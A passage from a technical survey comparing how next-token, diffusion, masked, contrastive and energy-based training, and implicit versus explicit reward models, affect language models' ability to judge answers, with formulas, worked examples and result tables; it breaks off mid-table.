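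Two-way attention could plausibly help a judge treat both answers alike, because in a one-way model the second answer can draw on the first but not the reverse. The study was a weak test of this, because its open diffusion judges do not attend freely in both directions. DiffusionGemma processes the prompt, including the answers it judges, from left to right, and uses two-way attention only in the block of text it is writing. LLaDA-2.1-flash divides text into blocks, and no block can attend to a later one. The accuracy test also could not have shown the benefit, because the judges rated each answer separately and the researchers derived the preferences from the ratings.

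The two Gemma models share most of their pretraining, so they come closest to a controlled comparison. Their accuracy and robustness did not differ significantly, and DiffusionGemma was slightly more consistent. Converting a next-token model to diffusion therefore changed its judging very little. DiffusionGemma was faster, typically returning a verdict on two answers in 1.2 seconds, compared with 6.3 for Gemma. It also rated answers from other diffusion models almost half a point lower on a ten-point scale than the other judges' ratings would predict. Gemma showed no significant bias of this kind for or against next-token models.

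### Facts that work in only one direction

One-way training more clearly limits recall. A model that learns that the fictional Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" often can't name the director when given the title. Researchers call this the reversal curse. If the name always comes first in the training text, next-token training teaches the model to predict the title from the name, but not the reverse.

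In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on many facts in both orders and on others in only one, then tested them on the missing reversals. Ordinary next-token models scored close to zero, while BERT-large, trained by masking, named 86.4 per cent of the fictional celebrities.

But two-way attention was not essential. The researchers also trained Gemma 3, with its usual one-way attention, on examples that put a partly masked copy of each fact before the full version. It then named 45.0 per cent of the celebrities. In a simpler artificial language, the same method reached 99.5 per cent. Both methods needed practice at predicting the name that the reverse question asks for, and their scores fell to zero when training never masked it. It is unclear how much better the masked method is, because BERT-large has 340 million parameters and this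 Gemma has 4 billion.

Diffusion models suffer less from the curse, and Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that masking is only part of the reason. Hiding the first word of "Power is Knowledge" trains a model to predict "Power" from a word to its right. The reverse question, "Knowledge is ...", requires the same prediction from a word to its left, which the model has not practised. In a network with one layer, the support that a visible word $B$ at position $j$ gives to a candidate word $A$ at position $i$ is

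$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

where $Y_{A,B}$ is the learned association between the words and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$. In common designs, position affects only the attention. Training in one order strengthens $Y_{A,B}$, and the reverse question can then use the same association, provided that enough attention still reaches $B$. Jeon and colleagues found signs of this mechanism in two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. The benefit thus comes from the objective and the network's design together.

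The reversal curse affects facts that a model has to recall. When the fact is in the prompt, strong models can often infer the reverse, so a judge with a reference text should be fairly safe. Even without one, a judge asked whether Daphne Barrington directed the film has her name in the prompt and could recall the fact in the order it learned it. The curse should therefore harm production more than judging, although neither study tested models as judges.

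### The missing experiment

Sorting the comparisons by what they hold fixed makes the gap in the evidence easy to find.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Still different | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues; Weller and colleagues | Size, data, architecture | Loss and attention together | Classification, retrieval |
| Charpentier and Samuel | Size, data, architecture, and attention at the test | Mix of objectives | Grammar, inference |
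| Vicentino | Data, number of steps | Loss, attention, size | Writing stories |
| Pan | The benchmark | Nearly everything | Judging answers |
| The two Gemma judges | Architecture, most of the pretraining | Later diffusion training | Judging answers |
| The other two pairs of diffusion and next-token judges | Rough capability | Nearly everything | Judging answers |

None of these studies trained models from scratch with different objectives, kept them otherwise matched, and had them judge answers. Some matched the pretraining but did not test judging, while others tested judging without separately pretrained, matched models.

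Researchers could already run a version of this experiment without pretraining new models, because Weller and colleagues have released the Ettin models. They could fine-tune the masked and next-token models in each pair on Pan's preference data, showing each model both answers together. Giving the next-token model the question and answers twice would help to separate the effect of one-way attention from that of the loss.

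Ettin's largest models have only 1 billion parameters, though, and can solve few of the problems whose answers they would be judging. A convincing test needs models that can solve the problems, and it should compare judges with equal problem-solving ability, since one might otherwise judge better only because it solves the problems better. It should also compare them at several points in training, because a single stopping point could favour either objective. In Vicentino's experiment, the next-token model had begun to overfit by step 14,000, while the diffusion model, which had about a third more parameters, was still improving at step 20,000.

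## Contrastive and energy-based training

Next-token and denoising training give a model a score for text as a by-product of prediction. Contrastive and energy-based training train the score directly, so they are the obvious alternatives if learning to predict text does not prepare a model well to evaluate it. The meaning of such a score depends on what the model was trained to distinguish.

### How a classifier learns a density

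Noise-contrastive estimation trains a classifier on an equal mixture of real examples and artificial ones from a noise distribution. Let $D(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to $x$ being real. If $x$ has probability $p_d$ in the data and $p_n$ in the noise, it adds on average

$$-\,p_d \log D(x) - p_n \log\bigl(1 - D(x)\bigr)$$

to the loss, up to a constant factor. The minimum is where $p_d / D = p_n / (1 - D)$, which gives

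$$D(x) = \frac{p_d}{p_d + p_n}, \qquad \log\frac{D(x)}{1 - D(x)} = \log\frac{p_d}{p_n}.$$

If a text has a probability of 0.02 in the data and 0.005 in the noise, the classifier should give a probability of 0.02 / 0.025, or 0.80, that the text came from the data. Those are odds of 4 to 1. The developer chose the noise and knows the 0.005, so multiplying it by 4 recovers the data probability of 0.02 without computing a partition function.

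The guarantee holds only for texts that the noise can produce. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) assumes in its theorem that the noise can produce exactly the same texts as the data. If a text occurs in the data but never in the noise, the best value of $D$ is 1 whether the text's true probability is 0.02 or 0.000002, so the score no longer reflects that probability. If a text occurs in neither, both of its terms in the loss are zero, and training doesn't constrain its score.

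That second case matters most for a judge. Suppose the real answer to "What is 17 times 23?" is always 391, and the comparison answers come from other questions, such as "Canberra" and "blue". The wrong answer 381 appears in neither set. The network can score it only by extrapolating, and the score will probably be high because 381 looks much more like 391 than like "blue".

### ELECTRA and Electric

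ELECTRA, which Kevin Clark and colleagues introduced in 2020, brought comparison examples into language model pretraining. A small masked model fills in hidden tokens with plausible guesses, and a larger network marks every token as original or replaced. The larger network learns from all the tokens, whereas BERT learns only from the hidden ones.

The labels record which word the writer used, not which word is correct, so this training is only partly practice at finding errors. If the small model changes "Canberra is the capital of Australia" to "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the larger model should mark "Sydney" as replaced. But if the writer mistakenly wrote "Sydney" and the small model changed it to "Canberra", the larger model should mark "Canberra" as replaced, even though it is correct.

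Electric, also from 2020, is the energy-based version. It gives every input token a single unnormalised score in its context, whereas BERT gives a normalised distribution over the vocabulary at each masked position (Ou, 2022, *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*). Adding up Electric's scores approximates the pseudolikelihood of a text in a single pass. Clark and colleagues found this useful for choosing among a speech recogniser's candidate transcripts. These candidates often differ by a word or two, so choosing among them depends mostly on judging plausibility, as does choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

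### Correcting a next-token model's samples

Random noise is too easy to spot, so Deng and colleagues used a strong next-token model as the noise. Like Lin and colleagues' hybrid, the resulting residual energy model multiplies the next-token probability by a correction for the whole text:

$$P(x) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(x)\,e^{-E(x)}$$

When the classifier compares real text with samples from $P_{\text{LM}}$, it has to learn the log ratio $-E(x)$, so training the energy means training a detector of machine-written text.

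To generate text, the system draws many drafts from the next-token model and picks one at random, weighting each by $e^{-E}$, where $E$ is the draft's energy. If three drafts have energies of −1, 0 and 1, their weights are 2.72, 1 and 0.37, so the system picks the first 67 per cent of the time. Deng and colleagues drew 10,000 40-token drafts for each passage.

They compared models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step, where lower is better. The table gives results on news articles with a 24-layer base model.

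| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token model | 203 million | 14.9 |
| The same, corrected token by token by a second next-token model | 406 million | 14.9 |
| The same, corrected by a one-way energy model | 406 million | 13.8 |
| The same, corrected by a two-way energy model | 406 million | 12.4 |
| One larger next-token model | 408 million | 13.9 |

The second and third rows come closest to a test of the objective, because the two correcting networks have nearly the same architecture. Scoring the whole text helped, but correcting each token did not. However, a single next-token model of the same total size did about as well as the one-way energy model. Only the network with two-way attention had a clear advantage, and it had also had masked pretraining on the same articles. Human raters did not significantly prefer the output of a one-way energy model to that of the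 base model, but they did prefer the output of the two-way versions.

The loss treats real and generated text symmetrically, so the energy model can succeed by learning to recognize whichever is simpler. Deng and colleagues warn that if the next-token model is weak, the energy model will learn its telltale flaws and little about good writing. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that such detectors are not robust to random changes in a text. A theoretical reason to expect this is that neither people nor good language models produce randomly garbled sentences.

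One practical advantage of energies for judging is that they can be added. If one energy is zero for accurate answers and large for all others, and a second does the same for concise answers, their sum is low only for answers that are both. Dai and Du describe how to build "or" and "not" similarly, without retraining. They caution that combining energies works only if the component energies are accurate and on comparable scales.

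### Energy-Based Transformers

Negative examples get harder to supply as outputs get longer, because there are exponentially more ways to be wrong. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, avoid them altogether. Their network takes a context and a candidate prediction and returns an energy. For text, the candidate is a distribution over the next token, which starts out random. The model improves it by moving downhill:

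$$\hat{y}_{i+1} = \hat{y}_i - \alpha \nabla_{\hat{y}_i} E(x, \hat{y}_i)$$

Here $x$ is the context and $\alpha$ is the step size. After a few steps, the ordinary next-token loss compares the result with the real next token, and training adjusts the network so that lowering the energy moves the result closer to that token.

Gladstone and colleagues describe this as learning to verify, and offer it as an answer to the "generative AI paradox", in which models write better than they understand. But the loss depends only on the prediction reached by following the energy's slope, not on the energy's value, so training does not directly require lower energy to mean a better prediction. The text and the target are also the same as in next-token training. Only the way the model gets from context to prediction differs, so these models provide little evidence about whether a different objective would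 produce better judges.

The energies carried some information about quality. When the model made five predictions for a token and kept the one with the lowest energy, perplexity improved by 4 to 8 per cent early in training and 10 to 14 per cent later. Early on, choosing among ten predictions was occasionally worse than choosing among two, probably because a larger set was more likely to include a bad prediction with a misleadingly low energy. These results concern single tokens, and Gladstone and colleagues did not test whether energy can be used to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

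They support their claim about understanding with an image experiment. They trained an energy-based model and a diffusion model to remove noise, then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal activity to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 5.3 per cent with the energy-based model's features and 0.3 per cent with the diffusion model's, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The ratio is large, but both classifiers are very poor, and the experiment tests the features rather than the energy.

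Training takes a lot of computation because each prediction requires gradients with respect to the candidate, and learning requires gradients of those gradients. The largest models had about 800 million parameters, and no run used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, about 1,300 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Within that range, the loss fell up to 35 per cent faster than a standard transformer's as data, size or compute increased, though the advantage was slight for size and compute. Despite this faster improvement, the energy-based model in one matched pair had worse perplexity on its pretraining text, 33.4 against 31.4, though it did better on three of four other datasets. The prediction that it would outperform the standard transformer at a thousand times the scale is an extrapolation.

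The method also works poorly when many different outputs are equally good. When a caption matched hundreds of training images, the method often generated a blurry picture, apparently because training merges nearby energy minima into one. Similarly, if a question has many acceptable answers, the model might assign the lowest energy to a compromise between them.

### Larger energy-based models in 2026

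In *OpenEBFM*, Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained energy-based language models with up to 1.03 billion parameters on up to 10 billion tokens. Their network starts from a random hidden state, updates it once to lower its energy in the current context, and predicts the next token from the updated state. The largest model averaged 44.7 per cent on 19 sets of questions, compared with 39.8 per cent for a GPT-style model of the same depth trained on the same number of tokens from the same web collection.

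These results are better than most people would have expected from energy-based language modelling a few years ago, but they come with two large qualifications. First, training on the same number of tokens does not mean using the same amount of compute, because the energy step adds computation to every update. Second, the energy is a score for a hidden state, not for a piece of text, so it isn't even set up to judge answers. Pu and colleagues could not train a larger model because the whole model had to fit on one processor. Current software does not readily split a model across processors when training needs second-order gradients.

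*Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) describes a transformer that assigns each image a single energy value and generates images from that energy alone, in the compressed space of an existing autoencoder. This is closer to the original idea of an energy-based model, though the aim is again to generate images rather than evaluate them.

The largest text models called energy-based have 7 billion parameters, but they are ordinary next-token models with a new kind of fine-tuning. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, had a model write short continuations and rewarded those whose internal features, as computed by a frozen copy of the model, resembled the features of the real continuation. They also penalised continuations for being too similar to each other. On programming problems, this matched reinforcement learning that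 used unit tests, without running any tests. The method does not train an evaluator, since the copy that does the scoring never changes. If anything, the result favours next-token pretraining, which had produced features good enough to guide further training.

### POLAR: which model wrote this?

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents POLAR, the largest contrastive experiment aimed directly at judging. In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses the actions; here, it is a language model writing responses. POLAR pretrains a reward model to recognise whether two responses came from the same policy.

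Dou and colleagues built the data from a pool of 184 policies, made up of 53 pretrained models, 78 intermediate checkpoints of another, and 53 chat models. For each opening passage, mostly taken from ordinary pretraining text, they picked two policies at random. The first wrote two continuations, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and the second wrote one, $B_1$. With $A_1$ as the reference, the reward model $r$ should score $A_2$ above $B_1$:

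$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(p, A_1, A_2) - r(p, A_1, B_1)\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the opening passage and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31.

The two models have 1.8 and 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 0.94 trillion and 3.6 trillion tokens of this material, respectively. Training the larger one took 175 hours on 912 H800 processors. Both began as InternLM2.5 models, which use one-way attention and had already been pretrained on ordinary next-token prediction. After the contrastive stage, Dou and colleagues fine-tuned them on 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that people had ranked. The best response served as the reference, and the model learned to rank the second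 above the third.

On a preference accuracy test of the same form, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model beat WorldPM, an ordinary reward model with 72 billion parameters, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. On science and technology questions, it scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 54.8 per cent for the best ordinary reward model.

Most of that gain did not come from the contrastive pretraining. Dou and colleagues also trained versions without that stage, and versions with neither that stage nor the reference response. They used each version to train InternLM3-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning and measured the result on 20 benchmarks. InternLM3-8B-Instruct averaged 56.5 on these benchmarks before this training.

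| Reward model | Preference accuracy, 1.8B | Preference accuracy, 7B | Policy's average, 1.8B | Policy's average, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference, no contrastive stage | 63.3 | 70.8 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Reference only | 72.6 | 76.5 | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Reference and contrastive stage | 74.0 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 63.2 |

At 7 billion parameters, the gain in average preference accuracy came from showing the model a good reference answer, and the contrastive stage added nothing. On the science and technology questions, the reference answer raised accuracy from 54.8 to 77.4 per cent, and the contrastive stage added the last 3.6 points.

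The stage mattered much more in reinforcement learning, where it raised the policy's average by 2.4 points with the larger reward model and by 3.1 with the smaller. A policy in training produces responses unlike any in a fixed test set, and a reward model that has seen text from 184 policies may be harder to exploit. The reward signal must have added something beyond imitation of the references, which came from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, because fine-tuning the policy directly on those references left its average at 56.4.

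This is the best evidence so far that contrastive pretraining can improve a judge, but it supports adding a contrastive stage to next-token pretraining, not replacing next-token pretraining. A fairer control would have used the same 3.6 trillion tokens for more next-token training before the fine-tuning.

### Same author, same mistake

Recognising which policy wrote a response is different from recognising whether the response is right. By the same reasoning as for noise-contrastive estimation, the ideal score under POLAR's loss is, up to a constant, the log of the probability that the policy behind the reference would write a response, divided by the probability that another policy would. Suppose the reference comes from a model that, when asked "What is 17 times 23?", answers 381 in 60 per cent of cases and 391, the correct answer, in 30 per cent. The other policies answer 381 in 10 per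 cent of cases and 391 in 80 per cent. If the reward model can identify which policy wrote the reference, the ratio is 6 for 381 and 0.375 for 391, so the ideal discriminator scores the wrong answer higher, by odds of 16 to 1.

The results fit this. Before fine-tuning on human rankings, the smaller POLAR model had a preference accuracy of 66.3 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent for a general-purpose text embedding, which measures only how similar a response is to the reference. Fine-tuning raised POLAR's accuracy to 74.0 per cent.

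Even after fine-tuning, the score mixes quality with resemblance to the reference answer. In one of Dou and colleagues' examples, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference answer is correct. The 7-billion-parameter model scored a correct answer in different words at −1.3 and a wrong answer in the reference's words at −9.5, so it was not just matching the wording. In another example, the task was to sum up the novel *Dune* in one short, witty sentence. A near copy of the reference that replaced the spice and sandworms with magic and dark wizards scored −7.7. An accurate summary that wasn't funny scored lower, at −8.6, though someone who cared more about accuracy than humor would prefer it.

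Dou and colleagues also found that the contrastive loss falls smoothly with model size, by about 9 per cent for each tenfold increase in parameters between 50 million and 1 billion. This trend predicts how well larger models will tell policies apart, but not how much better they would judge, since preference accuracy was unchanged at 7 billion parameters.

### Matching captions to pictures

Images allow a more direct comparison between contrastive and generative scores, because both kinds of model can rate how well a caption fits a picture. When CLIP learns to match a caption to a picture of a dog chasing a cat, the other captions in the batch might mention a bridge, a birthday cake and a bus. The model can then choose the right caption just by picking out the words "dog" and "cat". The caption "a cat chasing a dog" would reveal that a model ignored word order, but it is very unlikely to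 be in the same batch.

CLIP and similar models often give nearly the same score to two captions that use the same words in different orders. This weakness may be part of why OpenCLIP did so much worse when the wrong options were difficult in the experiments on the generative AI paradox.

Training a text-to-image diffusion model encourages attention to word order more than contrastive training does, because the model must use the caption to restore a damaged picture. If the caption describes a chase, for example, where a dog belongs in the picture depends on whether it is chasing or being chased. The 2023 experiments that introduced the diffusion classifier included Winoground, which tests matching two pictures to two captions made of the same words. The diffusion classifier chose the right captions more often than CLIP or OpenCLIP did, although it still failed on most of the pairs. The diffusion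 model used OpenCLIP's text encoder, so some information about word order must have survived in that encoder, and the contrastive readout failed to use it.

The generative score does better only under certain conditions. It works well for choosing between captions for one picture, where every comparison uses the same picture and noise. Choosing between pictures for one caption is much harder, because a plain or blurred picture is easier to restore regardless of the caption. The result also depends on how the method weights the different noise levels and whether the pictures resemble the model's training pictures.

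Adding captions with swapped words to each batch as negatives can repair contrastive training. The swaps must be chosen carefully, because a caption like "The grass is eating the horse" is wrong for nearly any picture, and a model can learn to reject it as odd without using the picture. "A cat chasing a dog" is a better negative because it would be right for some other picture.

### The same answers against different negatives

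The multiplication example shows how much the score depends on the negative examples. Suppose 90 per cent of the answers to "What is 17 times 23?" in the real data are 391 and 5 per cent are the mistake 381. The table gives the probability an ideal classifier would assign to each answer being real, for three sources of negative examples. The second source is the hypothetical language model that writes 391 with probability 0.684 and 381 with probability 0.081. In the third, 381 makes up 30 per cent of the wrong answers.

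| Negative examples | 391 | 381 |
|---|---|---|
| Random three-digit numbers | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| The language model's own answers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Answers that someone has marked wrong | 1.00 | 0.14 |

A classifier trained against random numbers learns to accept anything that people commonly write, including mistakes. The model's own answers are harder negatives, and they move the two scores in the right direction here, but only because this model makes the mistake more often than people do. If it made the mistake less often, the classifier would favour 381. If it matched people exactly, both scores would be 0.50 and the classifier would have nothing to learn. Only training on the marked answers reliably separates right answers from wrong ones.

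## Building a reward model on a next-token model

Developers usually build a reward model by fine-tuning a pretrained next-token model on pairs of responses in which a person has picked the better one. Pretraining on unfiltered text can help here. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes in order to correct them, but should not make them.

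### Learning from comparisons

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\bigr)$$

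where $y^+$ is the response the person chose, $y^-$ is the one they rejected and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If a reward model gives the answer 391 a score of 2.1 and 381 a score of −0.7, the difference of 2.8 means a 94 per cent chance that a person prefers 391, and the loss is 0.06. With the scores swapped, the loss would be 2.86. (POLAR's contrastive loss has the same form, with authorship in place of preference.)

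Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a question doesn't change the predicted preferences, so the scores only rank answers to the same question. The model also can't represent circular preferences. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits. This can easily happen when the comparisons come from many people with different tastes.

### Two rewards from one network

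An explicit reward model is the scalar reward model described earlier, with a linear layer in place of the one that predicts tokens:

$$r_{\text{EX}}(x, y) = u \cdot h(x, y)$$

Here $h(x, y)$ is the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes after reading the prompt and the whole response, and $u$ is a list of weights of the same length. The network learns to compute the hidden state during next-token pretraining, although fine-tuning usually adjusts the rest of the network as well as $u$.

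The implicit reward needs no new layer. It comes from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on language models, a high reward for the model $\pi$ minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Now define

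$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the partition function. Substituting this into the goal turns it into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models match, so the best possible model is $\pi_r$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of that model:

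$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. The remaining term is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log ratio of the trained model's probability of the answer to the reference model's.

The multiplication example shows that this works. With $\beta = 1$, the reward of 1 for 391 raises its probability from 0.684 to 0.855 and lowers that of 381 from 0.081 to 0.037. The log ratios are 0.22 and −0.78, which differ by exactly 1, the original difference in reward.

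Training a language model directly on the Bradley-Terry loss with this reward is called direct preference optimization, or DPO. The resulting model can both write and score answers, and the method needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every Bradley-Terry reward has an equivalent in this form, so in principle using the implicit reward loses no generality.

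A third construction fine-tunes the model's prompted verdict and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

| Construction | Score for an answer | What it keeps from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | Linear layer on the final hidden state | Everything except the layer that predicts tokens |
| Implicit reward | Change in the answer's log-probability since the reference model | The whole network |
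| Trained verdict | Probability of "Yes" | The whole network, but the score comes from a single token |

Masked reward models that fill in the number of the better answer are closely related to the third kind, and so are verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

The implicit reward compares an answer's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model, so it differs from raw probability. The two models are identical when preference training starts, so every answer has a reward of zero, and the penalties for length and unusual phrasing cancel out. The reward's accuracy therefore depends on how training on some answers changes the probability of others.

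### The same training, different accuracy

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit rewards on the same preference data, starting from the same models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. On new comparisons from the same source, neither had an advantage, and the explicit reward was more accurate in 52 per cent of the experiments. On comparisons from other sources, the explicit reward was more accurate more than 90 per cent of the time, and the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at worst.

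The difference also affected models trained on the scores. One 2-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4's answers 10.1 per cent of the time after ordinary DPO, according to an automatic judge that corrected for length. Two more rounds of training raised this to 13.9 per cent when an explicit reward model ranked the new answers, but only to 11.1 per cent when the implicit reward ranked them.

This is surprising, because the two judges share a network, a dataset and a loss, and differ only in the readout.

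### Must an implicit judge learn to write?

One explanation is based on the generation-verification gap. Raising an answer's implicit reward means raising its probability relative to the reference model, so the model seems to be learning to write good answers as well as to recognise them. If writing is harder, a model that has to learn both should be a worse judge than one that only learns to recognise good answers.

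In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask more generally why developers get better results by training a reward model and then using it for reinforcement learning than by training directly on the comparisons. The reward model learns from the same comparisons, so it can't add information about what people prefer. They prove that the two methods produce the same model if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards and training is perfect.

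The two routes gave different results in practice. Swamy and colleagues used DPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts, either on human comparisons or on the model's own summaries. In the second method, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, an explicit reward model ranked them, and training used the best and the worst. This method won by 10 to 12 percentage points in comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and the lead hardly changed with the amount of preference data. Nearly tripling the number of posts for the model to summarise barely helped, so the extra samples alone didn't explain the result.

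Their explanation is that a good rule for judging summaries is simpler than a good procedure for writing them. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model learns the rule first. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among the writing procedures that are best according to some simple rule, while direct training has to search among all of them. Token scores are harder to learn because, as in Blondel and colleagues' formula, each one must include the value of everything that could come next.

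Three experiments support this. A reward model much smaller than the model writing the summaries chose among them about as well as a reward model of the writer's size, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. When Swamy and colleagues limited summaries to two words, which made writing them hardly more complex than judging them, the advantage of the second method shrank to about 1 point at most. The advantage disappeared when they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human reference. Judging by ROUGE-L is no easier than writing, because it requires knowing the reference, and a model that knows the reference can write it out.

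### A judge that can't write

This argument explains why one method produces models that write better, but it doesn't follow that having to generate text makes the implicit reward worse at judging it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, by Noam Razin and colleagues, proves that a model can learn to verify responses without learning to generate them.

They call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct answer at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. Such a model ranks every pair of right and wrong answers correctly. Let $C(x)$ be the set of correct answers to $x$. The theorem is that an implicit reward can be a verifier with margin $\delta$ even if

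$$\pi(C(x) \mid x) \leq \pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x) \mid x)\,e^{\delta/\beta}$$

In other words, the chance of writing a correct answer need not rise by more than a fixed factor, however hard the problem is.

The proof constructs the model by multiplying the reference model's probability for every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaving the incorrect ones unchanged, and dividing everything by $Z(x)$ so that the total is one. The implicit reward is then $\delta - \beta \log Z(x)$ for every correct answer and $-\beta \log Z(x)$ for every incorrect one, a difference of exactly $\delta$. Since $Z(x)$ is greater than one, no correct answer's probability grows by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.01$ and a margin $\delta$ of 0.05, that factor is $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model writes a correct answer one time in a billion, the new model ranks every pair correctly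 but still writes a correct answer only about one time in seven million.

The theorem's bound weakens as the margin grows, and larger margins keep lowering the training loss. At $\beta = 0.01$, a margin of 1 makes the factor $e^{100}$, too large for the bound to rule anything out. The proof also constructs a probability distribution without showing that a network of limited size could represent it or that training would find it.

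Razin and colleagues filled part of this gap with an experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point in a network once. They generated random ten-point networks that each had at least one such route, and for each network they paired a correct route with an ordering of the points that was not a valid route. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 of these pairs and tested it on 200 more.

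| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct routes generated | Not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward was a slightly better judge, although the model it was computed from never wrote a correct route. Each trained model had only one attempt at each of the 1,200 networks, so its true success rate could be a fraction of a per cent, but that is far below its accuracy as a judge. Other network sizes and values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

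Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may help explain why models trained with reinforcement learning write better than models trained with DPO. They object only to using it to explain the difference in accuracy between the two rewards.

### When synonyms compete

Their own explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on the particular tokens in an answer. Suppose a model can reply to a question with one of four words, and its probabilities are 0.5 for "yes", 0.3 for "certainly", 0.1 for "no" and 0.1 for "nope". A person prefers "yes" to "no", so a training step adds 0.1 to the score behind "yes" and subtracts 0.1 from the score behind "no", before the model turns these scores into probabilities. With $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards become:

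| Word | In the training pair? | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes | Yes, preferred | +0.058 |
| no | Yes, rejected | −0.142 |
| certainly | No | −0.042 |
| nope | No | −0.042 |

The probabilities must sum to one, so the probability "yes" gains is taken partly from "certainly", which means the same thing. "Certainly" and "nope" lose equally, so the model learns nothing about which of the two is better.

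An explicit reward avoids this. If training changes only the linear layer, one step on a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ changes the reward of some other response $\bar{y}$ by

$$\Delta r_{\text{EX}} = \eta\, g\; h(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) \cdot \bigl(h(x, y^+) - h(x, y^-)\bigr)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the other response's prompt, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The reward rises if the hidden state of $\bar{y}$ is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. If pretraining has given "certainly" and "yes" similar hidden states, "certainly" gains too.

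For the implicit reward, the corresponding formula compares every token of the new response with every token of the training responses. Each comparison of a token $a$ in context $c_a$ with a token $b$ in context $c_b$ has a coefficient

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - p(a \mid c_b) - p(b \mid c_a) + \sum_v p(v \mid c_a)\,p(v \mid c_b)$$

where the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The coefficient is positive for identical tokens. It can be negative for different ones, especially when each would be probable in the other's place, as synonyms often are. For "certainly" and "yes" in the example, it is −0.44. Training on a good answer can therefore lower the reward of a good paraphrase.

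Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version for the case where answers are one token long and hidden states are fixed. The implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared as training answers stays at exactly 50 per cent, however long training lasts. The explicit reward eventually ranks every pair correctly that the best linear separator of the training hidden states does.

They tested the idea with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses agreed and the rejected ones disagreed, using a handful of fixed phrases. The explicit and implicit rewards both scored 100 per cent on the original phrases. On paraphrases, the explicit reward still scored 100 per cent, but the implicit reward scored about 2 per cent, far worse than guessing. Shared words may be part of the reason, since the paraphrased agreements all began with "My", as did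 half of the original disagreements.

Results were less one-sided in more realistic tests. Razin and colleagues trained both rewards on six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using either general chat or mathematics comparisons. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
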